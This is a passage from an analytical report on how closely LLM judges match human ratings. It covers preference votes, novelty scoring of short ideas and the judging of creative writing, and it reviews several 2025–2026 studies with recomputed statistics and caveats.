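Correcting for chance agreement between two answers lowers the figure from 0.85 to 0.70, which explains 15 of the 37 points between 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48. Ties could explain the other 22, though this is only an estimate, since the two studies used different samples of labels. If so, most of the gap comes from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie, and less of it from lucky guesses. These errors hardly matter to someone choosing between two clearly different answers, but they matter a lot to someone who needs the judge to detect when a new version of a product is no better than the old one.

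### Single votes from ordinary users

Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges, none of them in the study above, on 50,013 pairs from 17 existing datasets. Some of these datasets contain votes from ordinary users, and others have labels that depend on correctness. The results show the same contrast between the two kinds of dataset. Kimi-K3, the largest model tested, matched 93.5% of the correctness labels in JudgeBench but only 64.0% of the user votes in Chatbot Arena. Llama-4-Maverick matched 66.9% and 59.1%, so Kimi-K3 led by about 27 points on JudgeBench but only 5 on Chatbot Arena. No judge matched more than 65.4% of the Arena votes, and the average was 60.4%.

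Those percentages are lower than 85%, but they have no human baseline because nobody asked a second visitor about the same pair. The data therefore don't show how often two visitors would agree. If they would agree only 60% of the time, a judge at 65% is already doing about as well as anyone could, but if they would agree 80% of the time, the same judge falls well short.

The study's 21 judges matched untied MT-Bench labels only 62% of the time on average. The best reached 73.6%, while the weakest judge in the other study scored 78.8%. The scoring rules differ in one way that might matter, since a judge that calls a tie gets no credit on these pairs. Cao and colleagues also showed each judge the two answers in only one order when they asked for an overall verdict. Neither point obviously explains a difference of 20 points, and the researchers don't discuss it. MT-Bench percentages from different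 studies may therefore not be comparable.

### Long data-science reports

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, studied responses that take far longer to assess than MT-Bench answers, which can be read in a minute or two. On their website, users upload a dataset and describe what they want to learn from it. Two AI agents then analyse the data separately, working for 12 minutes on average, and each writes a report, typically 13 pages long, with charts and tables. The user votes for one report without knowing which models produced them, and cannot declare a tie. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

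The researchers gave 500 of these comparisons to three judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the user's vote 67.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%. With 500 comparisons, each figure is uncertain by about four points, so the three judges are effectively tied.

The judges differed more in how they ranked the 12 models. The rank correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These correlations are low for a ranking, where random errors tend to average out. The small sample may be part of the reason. Each model appears about 83 times in the 500 comparisons, and two rankings built from different sets of 500 human votes wouldn't match perfectly either. Sun and colleagues don't report how closely two such rankings would match, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the judges'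 errors.

Judges also appear to differ systematically from people. The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with more of a given feature, excluding ties on that feature.

| The report with ... | People chose it | Judges chose it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| a shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
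| more tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |

People tended to prefer reports with more visual material, while the judges tended to favour more thorough analysis. In their explanations, the judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. One user who had asked for an analysis of survival times chose a report with strong charts, but all three judges preferred the other report. Two of them praised it for dealing properly with subjects whose outcome was still unknown, and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

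The sizes of these gaps may be unreliable. Across all 2,038 comparisons, people chose the report with more figures 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. A random sample of 500 would almost never give rates 12 or 18 points higher, so the sample may have come from an unusual part of the data. If so, the 13-point gap on figures might not hold for the website as a whole.

On 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of cases, while users chose it in 41%. No expert checked the judges' view of which report was more correct, so the gap doesn't establish that attractive charts misled users. Users also knew what they wanted the analysis for, and the judges didn't. Someone exploring a dataset for the first time may reasonably prefer ten clear charts to a careful discussion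 of confidence intervals.

If the judges are right about correctness, though, their disagreement with users isn't entirely a fault. "Agreement with human preference" measures only how well a judge predicts what users will choose. A company that wants to predict which product users will choose should trust the votes, but a hospital that wants sound statistics might prefer the judge.

### Where to put an advert

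Preferences are hardest to predict when the two responses are nearly identical. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted one relevant advert into each answer in 258 chatbot conversations at four positions: before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. The rest of the answer stayed the same, though the advert's wording could change slightly to fit its surroundings. People compared the versions two at a time, once with the advert marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked.

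For every pair, a person answered six questions by choosing version A, version B or a tie:

- Which version reads more smoothly?
- In which is the advert easier to notice?
- Which better preserves the usefulness of the answer?
- Which advert would you be more likely to click?
- Which version feels more trustworthy and less manipulative?
- Which do you prefer overall?

This gives 18,576 labels, one for each question about each pair. Ties count as a third category.

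Eight leading models with no training on the task matched 44.0% to 48.1% of the labels when the advert was marked, and 46.2% to 50.3% when it wasn't. Guessing at random among the three answers would match a third of the labels. About 40% of the labels were A, another 40% were B, and the rest were ties, so always answering "A" would match about 40%. The eight models beat that by 4 to 10 points. A majority vote among them matched 47.9% when the advert was marked and 50.4% when it wasn't, about the same as the best single model.

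People preferred the advert late in the answer when it was unmarked, and after the answer when it was marked as sponsored. Seven of the eight judges wrongly favoured the position after the answer for unmarked adverts too, and their preference for it was often much stronger than people's. Scores for the four positions add up to 1, and for marked adverts, people gave the position after the answer 0.36, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.85. The judges were also inconsistent, and swapping versions A and B changed their choice about 31% of the time.

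Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the human labels from four-fifths of the conversations and tested it on the rest. Its score rose from 40.3% to 50.5% on marked adverts and from 36.5% to 55.8% on unmarked ones, ahead of all eight larger models. The researchers conclude that people's choices follow a pattern that a model can learn through training but doesn't pick up from prompting alone.

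That is true, but much of what the model learned was when people call a tie. Splitting the results by the human label makes this visible:

| Advert | Human label | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | A or B | 59% | 49% | 58% |
| Marked | Tie | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Unmarked | A or B | 60% | 39% | 56% |
| Unmarked | Tie | 3% | 22% | 53% |

The trained model was no better than GPT-5.4 where people had picked a side. Its whole advantage came from ties, which GPT-5.4 almost never called despite instructions to do so when uncertain. Results also differed across the six questions. On overall preference, the question closest to what most users of LLM judges want to know, GPT-5.4 scored 55.1% on marked adverts and the trained model scored 53.6%. On unmarked adverts, the trained model led with 59.1%, and the next best scored 55.3%.

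It is hard to say whether 50% is good, because only one person's label remains for each question and pair. The paper reports a reliability of about 0.97 for overall preference, based on splitting the conversations in half and checking that the four positions scored similarly in both halves. This shows that average preferences are stable, but not that two people would agree on a given pair. With differences this small, they might often disagree. The paper also gives the number of annotators as 12 in one place and about 30 in another.

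### When people see the same differences but choose differently

People sometimes disagree about which answer they prefer even when they read both answers the same way. In one example from Cao and colleagues' collection, a person who is sick of banana bread asks what else to make with three or four bananas. Answer A lists muffins, cookies, pancakes and smoothies. Answer B describes how to make a banana popsicle and adds that the writer's mother used to make them. All seven people who read the pair found that A covered a wider range and B told a better story, but three preferred A, two preferred B and two had no preference.

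The researchers describe this as a difference between perception, meaning how someone compares two answers on one quality, and prioritization, meaning how much that quality counts towards the overall choice. They gave the seven people 21 pairs on which LLM judges had disagreed, plus two controls. On the 21 disputed pairs, two people agreed 92.8% of the time about qualities such as clarity or specificity, but only 57.6% of the time about which answer was better.

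The majority of the seven people and the majority of the 21 models also gave the same verdict in 54 of 55 comparisons of a quality. But they picked the same winner in only 13 of the 22 pairs that had a human majority, so the models often chose differently from people despite noticing the same qualities.

The 92.8% and 57.6% figures can't be assumed to hold for chat answers in general, because the researchers chose pairs that models disagreed about and whose differences were easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three qualities per pair. Their much larger test on models, in which judges compared every pair on 87 qualities in both orders, shows how much the result depends on such choices. Even judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. With a single order for everything,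 agreement was 76.5% on qualities and 76.7% on the overall choice, so judges no longer agreed more on qualities.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts rather than taste. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. In many of the cases where they disagreed on these questions, at least one judge must have been mistaken.

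Accounting for different priorities can improve a judge's predictions. Cao and colleagues kept each model's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used a dataset's own labels to learn how much each quality should count. Averaged over the 21 judges, agreement with MT-Bench labels rose from 62.1% to 78.5%, but agreement with Chatbot Arena votes rose only from 60.4% to 63.8%. The second gain may be small partly because a single set of weights can represent an average voter's priorities but can't suit both someone who wants a list and someone who wants a story. The method also assumes that the qualities simply add up, and people may weigh them differently for a recipe than for a legal question.

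For pairs like the banana answers, a judge that names one winner will disagree with many people, however well it reads them. A developer can make such a judge more useful by asking it about particular qualities, then deciding which ones the product's users care about.

The results for preference, with those for correctness alongside, are as follows. A range covers all the judges in a study.

| Task | Study | Labels | Ties | Human baseline | Judge accuracy |
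|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench chat answers, 2023 | Zheng and colleagues | Single votes | Excluded | 81% | 85% (GPT-4) |
| MT-Bench chat answers, 2026 | Norman and colleagues | Human preference | Excluded | None | 79–85% |
| Chatbot Arena answers | Cao and colleagues | Single votes | Human ties excluded | None | 47–65% |
| Data-science reports | Sun and colleagues | One vote by the user who set the task | Not allowed | None | 66–67% |
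| Advert placement | Ai and colleagues | One verdict per question and pair | Third category | None | 44–50%; 51–56% after training |
| Persuasive arguments | Bamberger and colleagues | Majority vote | Not allowed | 65% | 72% (GPT-5-mini) |
| JudgeBench | Norman and colleagues | Objective correctness | None in the labels | Not applicable | 65–96% |

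## Judging the novelty of short answers and solutions

Psychologists have long measured originality with the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a fork or a tin can. Other people then rate the originality of each use, often on a five-point scale. The raters usually work separately and without detailed criteria, relying on their own sense of what is original, and researchers combine their scores. Most uses are only a few words long, so an LLM judge's scores should depend mostly on the idea rather than on style or length.

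### One judge against two raters

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had the open model Qwen3.6-27B score uses that another model had generated. The study checked this judge on 147 older responses from people, which two human raters had already scored for originality, surprise and utility.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from disagreement between the raters. They used a version that ignores a constant difference in strictness. For two raters with scores *x* and *y*,

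ICC = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*)).

If one rater gives three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ICC is 1. If the first rater gives them 1, 3 and 5 and the second gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ICC is 0.8, because the second rater uses a narrower range even though the order is the same.

| Rating | Two people with each other | Judge with first person | Judge with second person | Judge with their mean |
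|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Surprise | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Utility | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on all three ratings. The gap is clearest for surprise. For originality, the 95% interval for the judge's agreement with the mean rating (0.33 to 0.60) overlaps the interval for the two people's agreement with each other (0.50 to 0.73).

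The judge matched the first human rater's originality score exactly on 52% of responses and the second's on 48%, while the two raters matched each other on 48%. The judge did worse because its misses were larger. It was two or more points away from the first rater on 16% of responses and from the second on about 10%, while the two raters were that far apart on about 1%. Such misses matter most to someone who uses a judge to pick the few most original ideas from a long list, because an inflated score can put a dull idea among those picked.

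Part of the judge's disagreement with people on originality came from eight responses with codes marking them as invalid. When Moon and colleagues removed them, the judge's ICC with the human mean rose from 0.47 to 0.57, while the ICC between the two people rose from 0.63 to 0.68. On utility, the judge ordered responses more like people than its ICC of 0.38 suggests. Its rank correlation with the human mean was 0.58, so it probably spread its scores over the scale differently than people did.

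Quality can be as hard for a model to judge as originality. The same model rated the quality of 750 answers to open-ended chat prompts, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the average ratings of about 25 people. Averages from two halves of the human panel correlated at 0.62. People had rated most of these answers fairly highly, so the model had mainly small differences to detect.

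Some language models miss differences in creativity that are obvious to people, even in answers of a few words. *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *JudgeProfile*, tested models on 541 pairs of uses for a bowl. The human creativity scores in each pair were more than two points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 85% on the paper's agreement measure and o3 reached 84%, but GPT-4o reached only 62%.

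### Thirty solutions ranked by five people

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The study used MacGyver, a collection of practical problems that call for unconventional uses of everyday objects. Five people each ranked 30 solutions by novelty. An LLM judge compared the solutions in pairs, and a sorting procedure turned its verdicts into a ranking. That ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the average of the five human rankings. Correlations between pairs of human rankings were lower, ranging from 0.33 to 0.57 and averaging 0.49.

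The judge's 0.80 and the people's 0.49 aren't comparable, because only the judge was scored against a pooled ranking. If people correlate with one another at *r*, one person should correlate with the average of *k* others at about

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.49 and four others, this gives 0.63. The calculation treats the five people as interchangeable, but 0.63 is a better baseline than 0.49, and it reduces the judge's lead from 0.31 to 0.17. With only 30 solutions, the judge's correlation could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.9, so even this smaller lead is uncertain.

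The choice of solutions may also have made the task easier. They came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna 7B, which differ greatly in ability. Suppose each model had supplied ten solutions, and people had ranked all of the first model's solutions above all of the second's, and all of the second's above all of the third's. A judge that put the three models in the same order, but ordered each model's solutions at random, would still achieve an average correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. The real solutions were surely less neatly separated. Still, the overall correlation doesn't measure how well the judge ranks solutions from the same model, which is what someone choosing between several ideas from one strong model needs to know.

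### Marketing ideas from 16 models

Results are far worse when judges rank models on creative work for advertisers. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people working in advertising, marketing and strategy compared 11,012 pairs of responses from 16 models. Each response offered one of 100 brands an insight of under 10 words, a campaign idea of under 50 words, or a deliberately unconventional "wild idea", also of under 50 words.

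The researchers then had three LLM judges compare the same pairs in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. They tried three judging prompts. One rewarded clear strategic thinking, one rewarded surprise, and one balanced originality with writing quality. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking, with the range across the three prompts.

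| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 0.31–0.33 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Ideas | 0.24–0.48 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Wild ideas | 0.60–0.63 | 0.41–0.57 | 0.27–0.34 |

Bhat and colleagues conclude that LLM judges should not rank models for this kind of work. The low correlations give no reason to trust the judges, but they may partly reflect how little people distinguished between the models. The researchers gave each model a strength score, θ, such that the chance of model *i* beating model *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Over all three tasks, the scores of the strongest and weakest models were 0.45 apart, so people preferred the strongest to the weakest in only about 61% of direct contests.

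On a single task, that gap rarely exceeded 0.3. Each model took part in roughly 460 comparisons per task, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would spread 16 equally good models over about 0.3 points. A second group of professionals might therefore have ranked the models noticeably differently. The correlations are also imprecise, since each rests on only 16 models. The lowest, 0.04, is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the highest, 0.63, with one from about 0.2 to 0.9.

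The human votes reflected more than novelty. Participants had no scoring guide and chose the response they would pick in a real review, so they could reward an idea for suiting the brand. That may be why telling the judges to reward surprise did not bring their choices closer to people's overall. Preferences also differed by country. The judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, unlike participants as a whole. American participants did favour o3, but British and Australian participants tended to favour DeepSeek Chat.

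### Why a shared prompt helps

It is hard to say which of two answers is more creative without knowing the question. Cao, Wang and colleagues give the example of "Your neighbor's alarm" and "Invest in the Future", neither of which is obviously more creative than the other. But if the question was what wakes you up besides an alarm, "Your neighbor's alarm" is a good joke, and it is plainly more creative than "Sunshine, birdsong, or your phone vibrating."

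When three people rated 400 pairs of texts without any context, their ICC was 0.59. It rose to 0.75 when the two texts answered the same prompt and the raters could see it. Raters who see the prompt can work out what an ordinary answer would be and recognise a departure from it. When both texts answer the same prompt, raters can also judge them against the same set of possible answers. With different prompts, they have to decide whether an unusual answer to a dull question is more novel than an ordinary answer to a strange one. The experiment apparently changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

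The researchers built a test of about 3,000 comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The responses were mostly in Chinese and included jokes, poems and ordinary answers. Thirty people rated them on a four-point scale, and the average ratings were very stable, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.92. If all 30 rated every response, the ICC for a single person's ratings would be only about 0.28. The labels are therefore a good guide to what a crowd finds creative, but a judge that matches them may often disagree with an individual reader.

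### How models reach an originality score

A judge can predict people's originality scores without weighing the same qualities they do. Psychologists often treat originality as a mixture of remoteness (how far an idea is from everyday ones), uncommonness (how few people would suggest it) and cleverness. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate the originality of solutions to design problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments retain information. They explained each rating and then scored the solution on the three qualities. About half first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5.

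GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same task. The researchers compared everyone's originality scores with reference scores from at least three other raters with engineering training:

| Rater | Correlation without examples | Correlation with examples |
|---|---|---|
| People with science or engineering degrees | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| The two models | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.74 and 0.76 |

This comparison is fairer than many, because people and models were scored against the same combined label and neither had contributed to it. But the human correlations appear to pool ratings from more than 30 people per group, and some people rate more strictly than others. Each model applied one standard throughout, which would give it an advantage even if it recognized originality no better than a typical participant.

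The scores for the three qualities suggest that the models judged ideas differently than people did. Among people, correlations between the four ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so an idea could be rare without being especially clever. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were more strongly correlated even without examples, and with examples, some of its correlations with originality reached 0.99. Its cleverness score then added almost no information to its originality score. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same trend less strongly.

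The examples also affected people and models differently. People who saw them relied more on cleverness and less on remoteness, perhaps because they no longer had to recall ordinary solutions for comparison. In GPT-4o-mini, ratings of all three qualities correlated more strongly with originality ratings when examples were given.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers asked for the scores. Each model wrote all four in one reply, starting with originality, so the later scores could have followed the first. Asking for each score in a separate call would test this. Until someone does that, a developer who asks a small model for separate novelty and cleverness scores should check whether the two ever differ, because both may reflect one overall impression.

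### Computed measures of novelty

The simplest ways to calculate novelty without a judge use the words themselves. On the test of about 3,000 comparisons, Cao, Wang and colleagues included perplexity, which is how unpredictable a language model finds a text, and the Creativity Index, which rewards word sequences that are missing from a reference collection. Perplexity had a kappa of −0.04 with the human labels, no better than chance, and the Creativity Index reached 0.23. As judges, GPT-4o reached 0.52 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The researchers had left out pairs whose average human scores differed by between 0.1 and 0.3 points, which removed many borderline cases, but the LLM judges' advantage is large.

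Measures of semantic distance try to compare meanings rather than words. A program called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The novelty of a response is its distance from the nearest text in a comparison set. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's entire training data as that set. The method first finds the 100 passages closest to a response, then compares shorter stretches of text more carefully. It divides the resulting similarity by the typical similarity for human writing of the same kind, because even new human writing resembles something in a collection that large.

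To test whether the distance score matched human judgments of novelty, the researchers took 149 questions that two versions of a small model had both answered correctly. One person, who didn't know which version had written which answer, picked the more novel or creative answer to each question. These choices matched the distance score 83% of the time.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. One version had received extra training to follow instructions, and the researchers picked the two versions because the score already rated them very differently. A rule that always chose the instruction-trained version, or always chose the longer answer, might have matched the person's choices about as often as the score did. For example, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, the basic version wrote only that it isn't harmful, while the other gave a warning and some advice. Only one person made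 the choices, so we also can't tell how often a second person would have agreed.

Distance measures can also rate nonsense as novel, because it is far from everything. Davydov and colleagues therefore counted only correct answers in their tests on specific tasks. When Moon and colleagues gave a model gibberish descriptions of people to imitate, it replied with uses such as "shield from *nasnorn* rain", where the invented word made an ordinary idea look remote. They had to delete such words before measuring distance. An LLM judge can at least reject meaningless answers if instructed to.

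A different approach measures how varied a model's ideas are. Tan and colleagues sampled ten possible next steps at each stage of a solution, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how evenly the model's probability was spread across the groups. This measure, semantic entropy, agreed with the majority of three people on which model's ideas were more varied (kappa 0.56), slightly better than a simple measure of semantic similarity did (0.49). But it measures the variety of possible next steps, so it can't show which of two finished answers is more novel.

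### When judges agree with each other

Without human ratings, researchers may check one LLM judge against another. High agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge, but both judges may make the same errors about what people find novel. In the study of design problems, the scores from GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.88, but their originality scores correlated with the human reference at only 0.60 to 0.76.

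Bhat and colleagues found a wider gap when they gave their 16 models general creativity exercises, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube or imagining a world in which rain falls upward. Their three judges ranked the models in broadly similar orders, but on three of these exercises GPT-4o's originality scores had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.33 with the professionals' ranking. The low correlations show that agreement among judges on a general test is a poor guide to which model professionals will find creative in their own field. They don't prove the judges wrong about the exercises, because the professionals had judged marketing work instead.

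Machine judgments can also be mistaken for human ones when researchers reuse them. Tan and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 to 0.47 between semantic entropy and novelty rankings of MacGyver solutions. In the main text, they attribute these rankings to the LLM judge, but in an appendix they describe what appear to be the same correlations as agreement with human rankings. People had ranked only the 30 solutions used to check the judge.

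Even with a reliable judge, the meaning of a novelty score depends on how novelty is defined. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's novelty as its distance from the nearest of several responses by an unmodified model. Chen, He and colleagues varied the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's request. On an LLM-judged scale from 1 to 5, average novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. If the judge followed this definition, the starting score of 1.00 is expected, because a model's ordinary responses closely resemble each other. The higher score means that the new responses differ from what the model usually writes, but their ideas may still be familiar to a reader.

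## Judging creative writing

Unlike a new use for an object, a story has a voice, a pace and an ending, and readers may prefer a familiar plot told well to a strange one told badly. The published results for fiction seem to conflict. In one study, an LLM judge picked the more popular of two stories 73% of the time. In another, a judge gave nearly every story top marks, and its ratings of surprise were unrelated to readers' ratings.

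### Reddit votes as labels

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post ideas for stories, write stories in reply and upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses these votes to build a test of 2,480 pairs of stories averaging 550 words. For each pair, the judge has to pick the story with more votes.

Raw vote counts would make poor labels, because an early story has longer to collect votes and long stories tend to beat short ones. The researchers therefore kept only pairs that met three conditions:

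- Both stories had at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and neither was extremely long.
- The vote counts differed by at least 25%.
- The story with more votes appeared later than the other, so extra time could not explain its lead.

The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until the winners were shorter as often as they were longer. To see how much these controls mattered, they also trained a small model on data without them. Without the timing condition, the model's accuracy on the final test levelled off at 65%. Without the length balancing, it reached 70% but usually just chose the longer story.

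Ten models judged the pairs without any special training. Each explained its choice before naming a winner, and saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
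| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

Fein and colleagues then trained small models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. A reward model that scores each story separately reached 78%, as did a model that compares both stories and picks the better one. The best trained model was a Llama model the same size as the weakest judge in the table.

Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained models to write out their reasoning before naming the winner. They suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality. But the models had learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, so those explanations, rather than reasoning itself, may have caused the drop. The untrained judges all gave explanations, so their results don't show whether they would have done better without explaining.

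All ten untrained judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and 73% may be well below what the models of late 2026 can do. *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses the test, running newer reward models on it in both orders, and notes that the 2,480 records include repeated comparisons. Small differences between judges are therefore less certain than they would be with 2,480 distinct comparisons.

### What votes do and do not measure

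Forum users vote on whichever stories they happen to read, and each story's total combines the votes of everyone who chose to vote. No one is asked to read two stories and choose between them, so the data contain no human baseline, and a typical reader might score higher or lower than 73%.

Votes also depend on things other than good writing. Fein and colleagues mention humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. The timing condition removes the advantage of posting early, but a popular author can post late and still win. *LitBench* (2025), the first version of the paper, also notes that Reddit's users are more often male and educated than the general public.

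The votes do carry some information about the writing. A simple model using only a few interpretable features of the stories predicted the winner 61% of the time. Winning stories more often showed a character's inner thoughts, used dark humour or played with the fact that they were stories, while losing stories more often stopped to explain an invented world. These differences could reflect what makes fiction good in general, or just what this forum's users enjoy.

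Other tests suggest that the trained models mostly learned the forum's taste. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Stories ranked so far apart should have been easy to tell apart, but people preferred the top-ranked story only 56% of the time, although some of the shortfall must reflect disagreement among readers. The first version also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. On five other writing tests, the trained model scored 67% on imitations of famous authors and between 47% and 54% on the rest.

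### Pairs without obvious flaws

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test whether judges can recognise good prose, since a judge might do well on ordinary writing tests just by spotting errors. Twenty language models wrote texts in genres from poetry to product manuals, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The test includes a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least a point. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

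Fourteen LLM judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Two of them had also been tested on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71.0% on LitBench to 49.3% on the English pairs, and o4-mini fell from 70.0% to 56.6%. Weaker judges therefore can't explain the lower scores, but differences in the data might. The new pairs include machine-written texts, cover more genres and have labels from trained annotators instead of voters.

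*Beyond Correctness* describes the judges as no better than chance, which is roughly true of their average but not of the individual judges. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would nearly always score within three points of 50%, but Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, which is too low for guessing, so it must have tended to choose the texts that the annotators liked less. The average therefore combines judges whose preferences partly match the annotators' with judges whose preferences differ.

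Only one of the three reward models that reason before answering reached the 81.8% accuracy that the benchmark claims for such models, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Among the untrained judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). These results and the drop in LitBench give little reason to expect a judge of fiction to improve simply by writing out its reasoning.

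Some of the other figures need care too:

- The paper stresses how much accuracy varies between genres, with one reward model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry. The percentages imply about 11 pairs in that group, so the model got 2 of them right.
- Two different reward models have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.
- Length may still be a clue. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

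### Finding the phrases that writers call novel

Saakyan and colleagues, whose study of rare word sequences appears earlier in this report, tested judges on individual expressions rather than whole stories. Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 annotations of expressions in passages of about 400 words. In the main study, half of the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction, and language models wrote the other half.

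An increase of one standard deviation in the rarity of an expression's word sequence roughly doubled the odds that a writer found it creative. But the writers called only 7% of the expressions novel, so most expressions that any simple rule picks out will be ordinary. This is partly why about 91% of judgements on the rarest expressions were negative.

The writers also seldom marked the same expressions as novel. Their roughly 600 "novel" marks fell on 589 different expressions. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, but they used a version that assumes chance agreement of 50%, so 0.78 corresponds to raw agreement of 89%. If each writer calls 7% of expressions novel, two writers will agree by chance on 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%, of expressions, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.15.

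The researchers then tested how well five leading models could find the expressions that at least one of three writers had marked. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that a writer had marked with the share of marked expressions that the model found. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions, compared with 10 for random choices. For expressions that seemed out of place, it scored 13.5, compared with 2.3. The other leading models did about as well as GPT-5, and models trained on the writers' annotations did worse.

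A score of 41 may not be as poor as it looks, because the model had to match the combined choices of three people who rarely agreed. A writer might not have done better, but the researchers didn't score one writer against the others in the same way. The score for out-of-place expressions is more worrying for anyone who wants a judge to help edit a draft, because the judge would miss most of the real problems or mostly raise complaints that no writer had made.

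The researchers also checked whether these phrase counts predict which of two passages people prefer. Three expert writers had compared trained writers' imitations of famous authors with language models' imitations. GPT-5 counted the novel expressions in each passage, adjusted for length. Experts were more likely to prefer passages with higher counts, with an odds ratio of 1.88. If two passages were otherwise evenly matched, a one-step gap in novelty (presumably one standard deviation) would raise the more novel passage's chance of being preferred from 50% to 65%. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.1.

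Each of these pairs contained one passage by a person and one by a language model. In the main study, the odds that writers would call a model's expression creative were 50% to 59% of the odds for a human author's. GPT-5's count may therefore have predicted the experts' choices partly by indicating which passage a person had written. It is unclear whether the count would help an editor choose between two human drafts. When ordinary users chose between two texts by language models, the odds ratio was 1.24, close to the value of 1 that indicates no effect.

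The advantage over simpler measures was also small. The Creativity Index, which is based only on word sequences, had an odds ratio of 1.66 on the expert pairs.

### Scoring whole stories from 1 to 5

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested pointwise scores for whole stories. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who or what had written them. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did the same, with a separate call for each quality. Six of the qualities are shown here:

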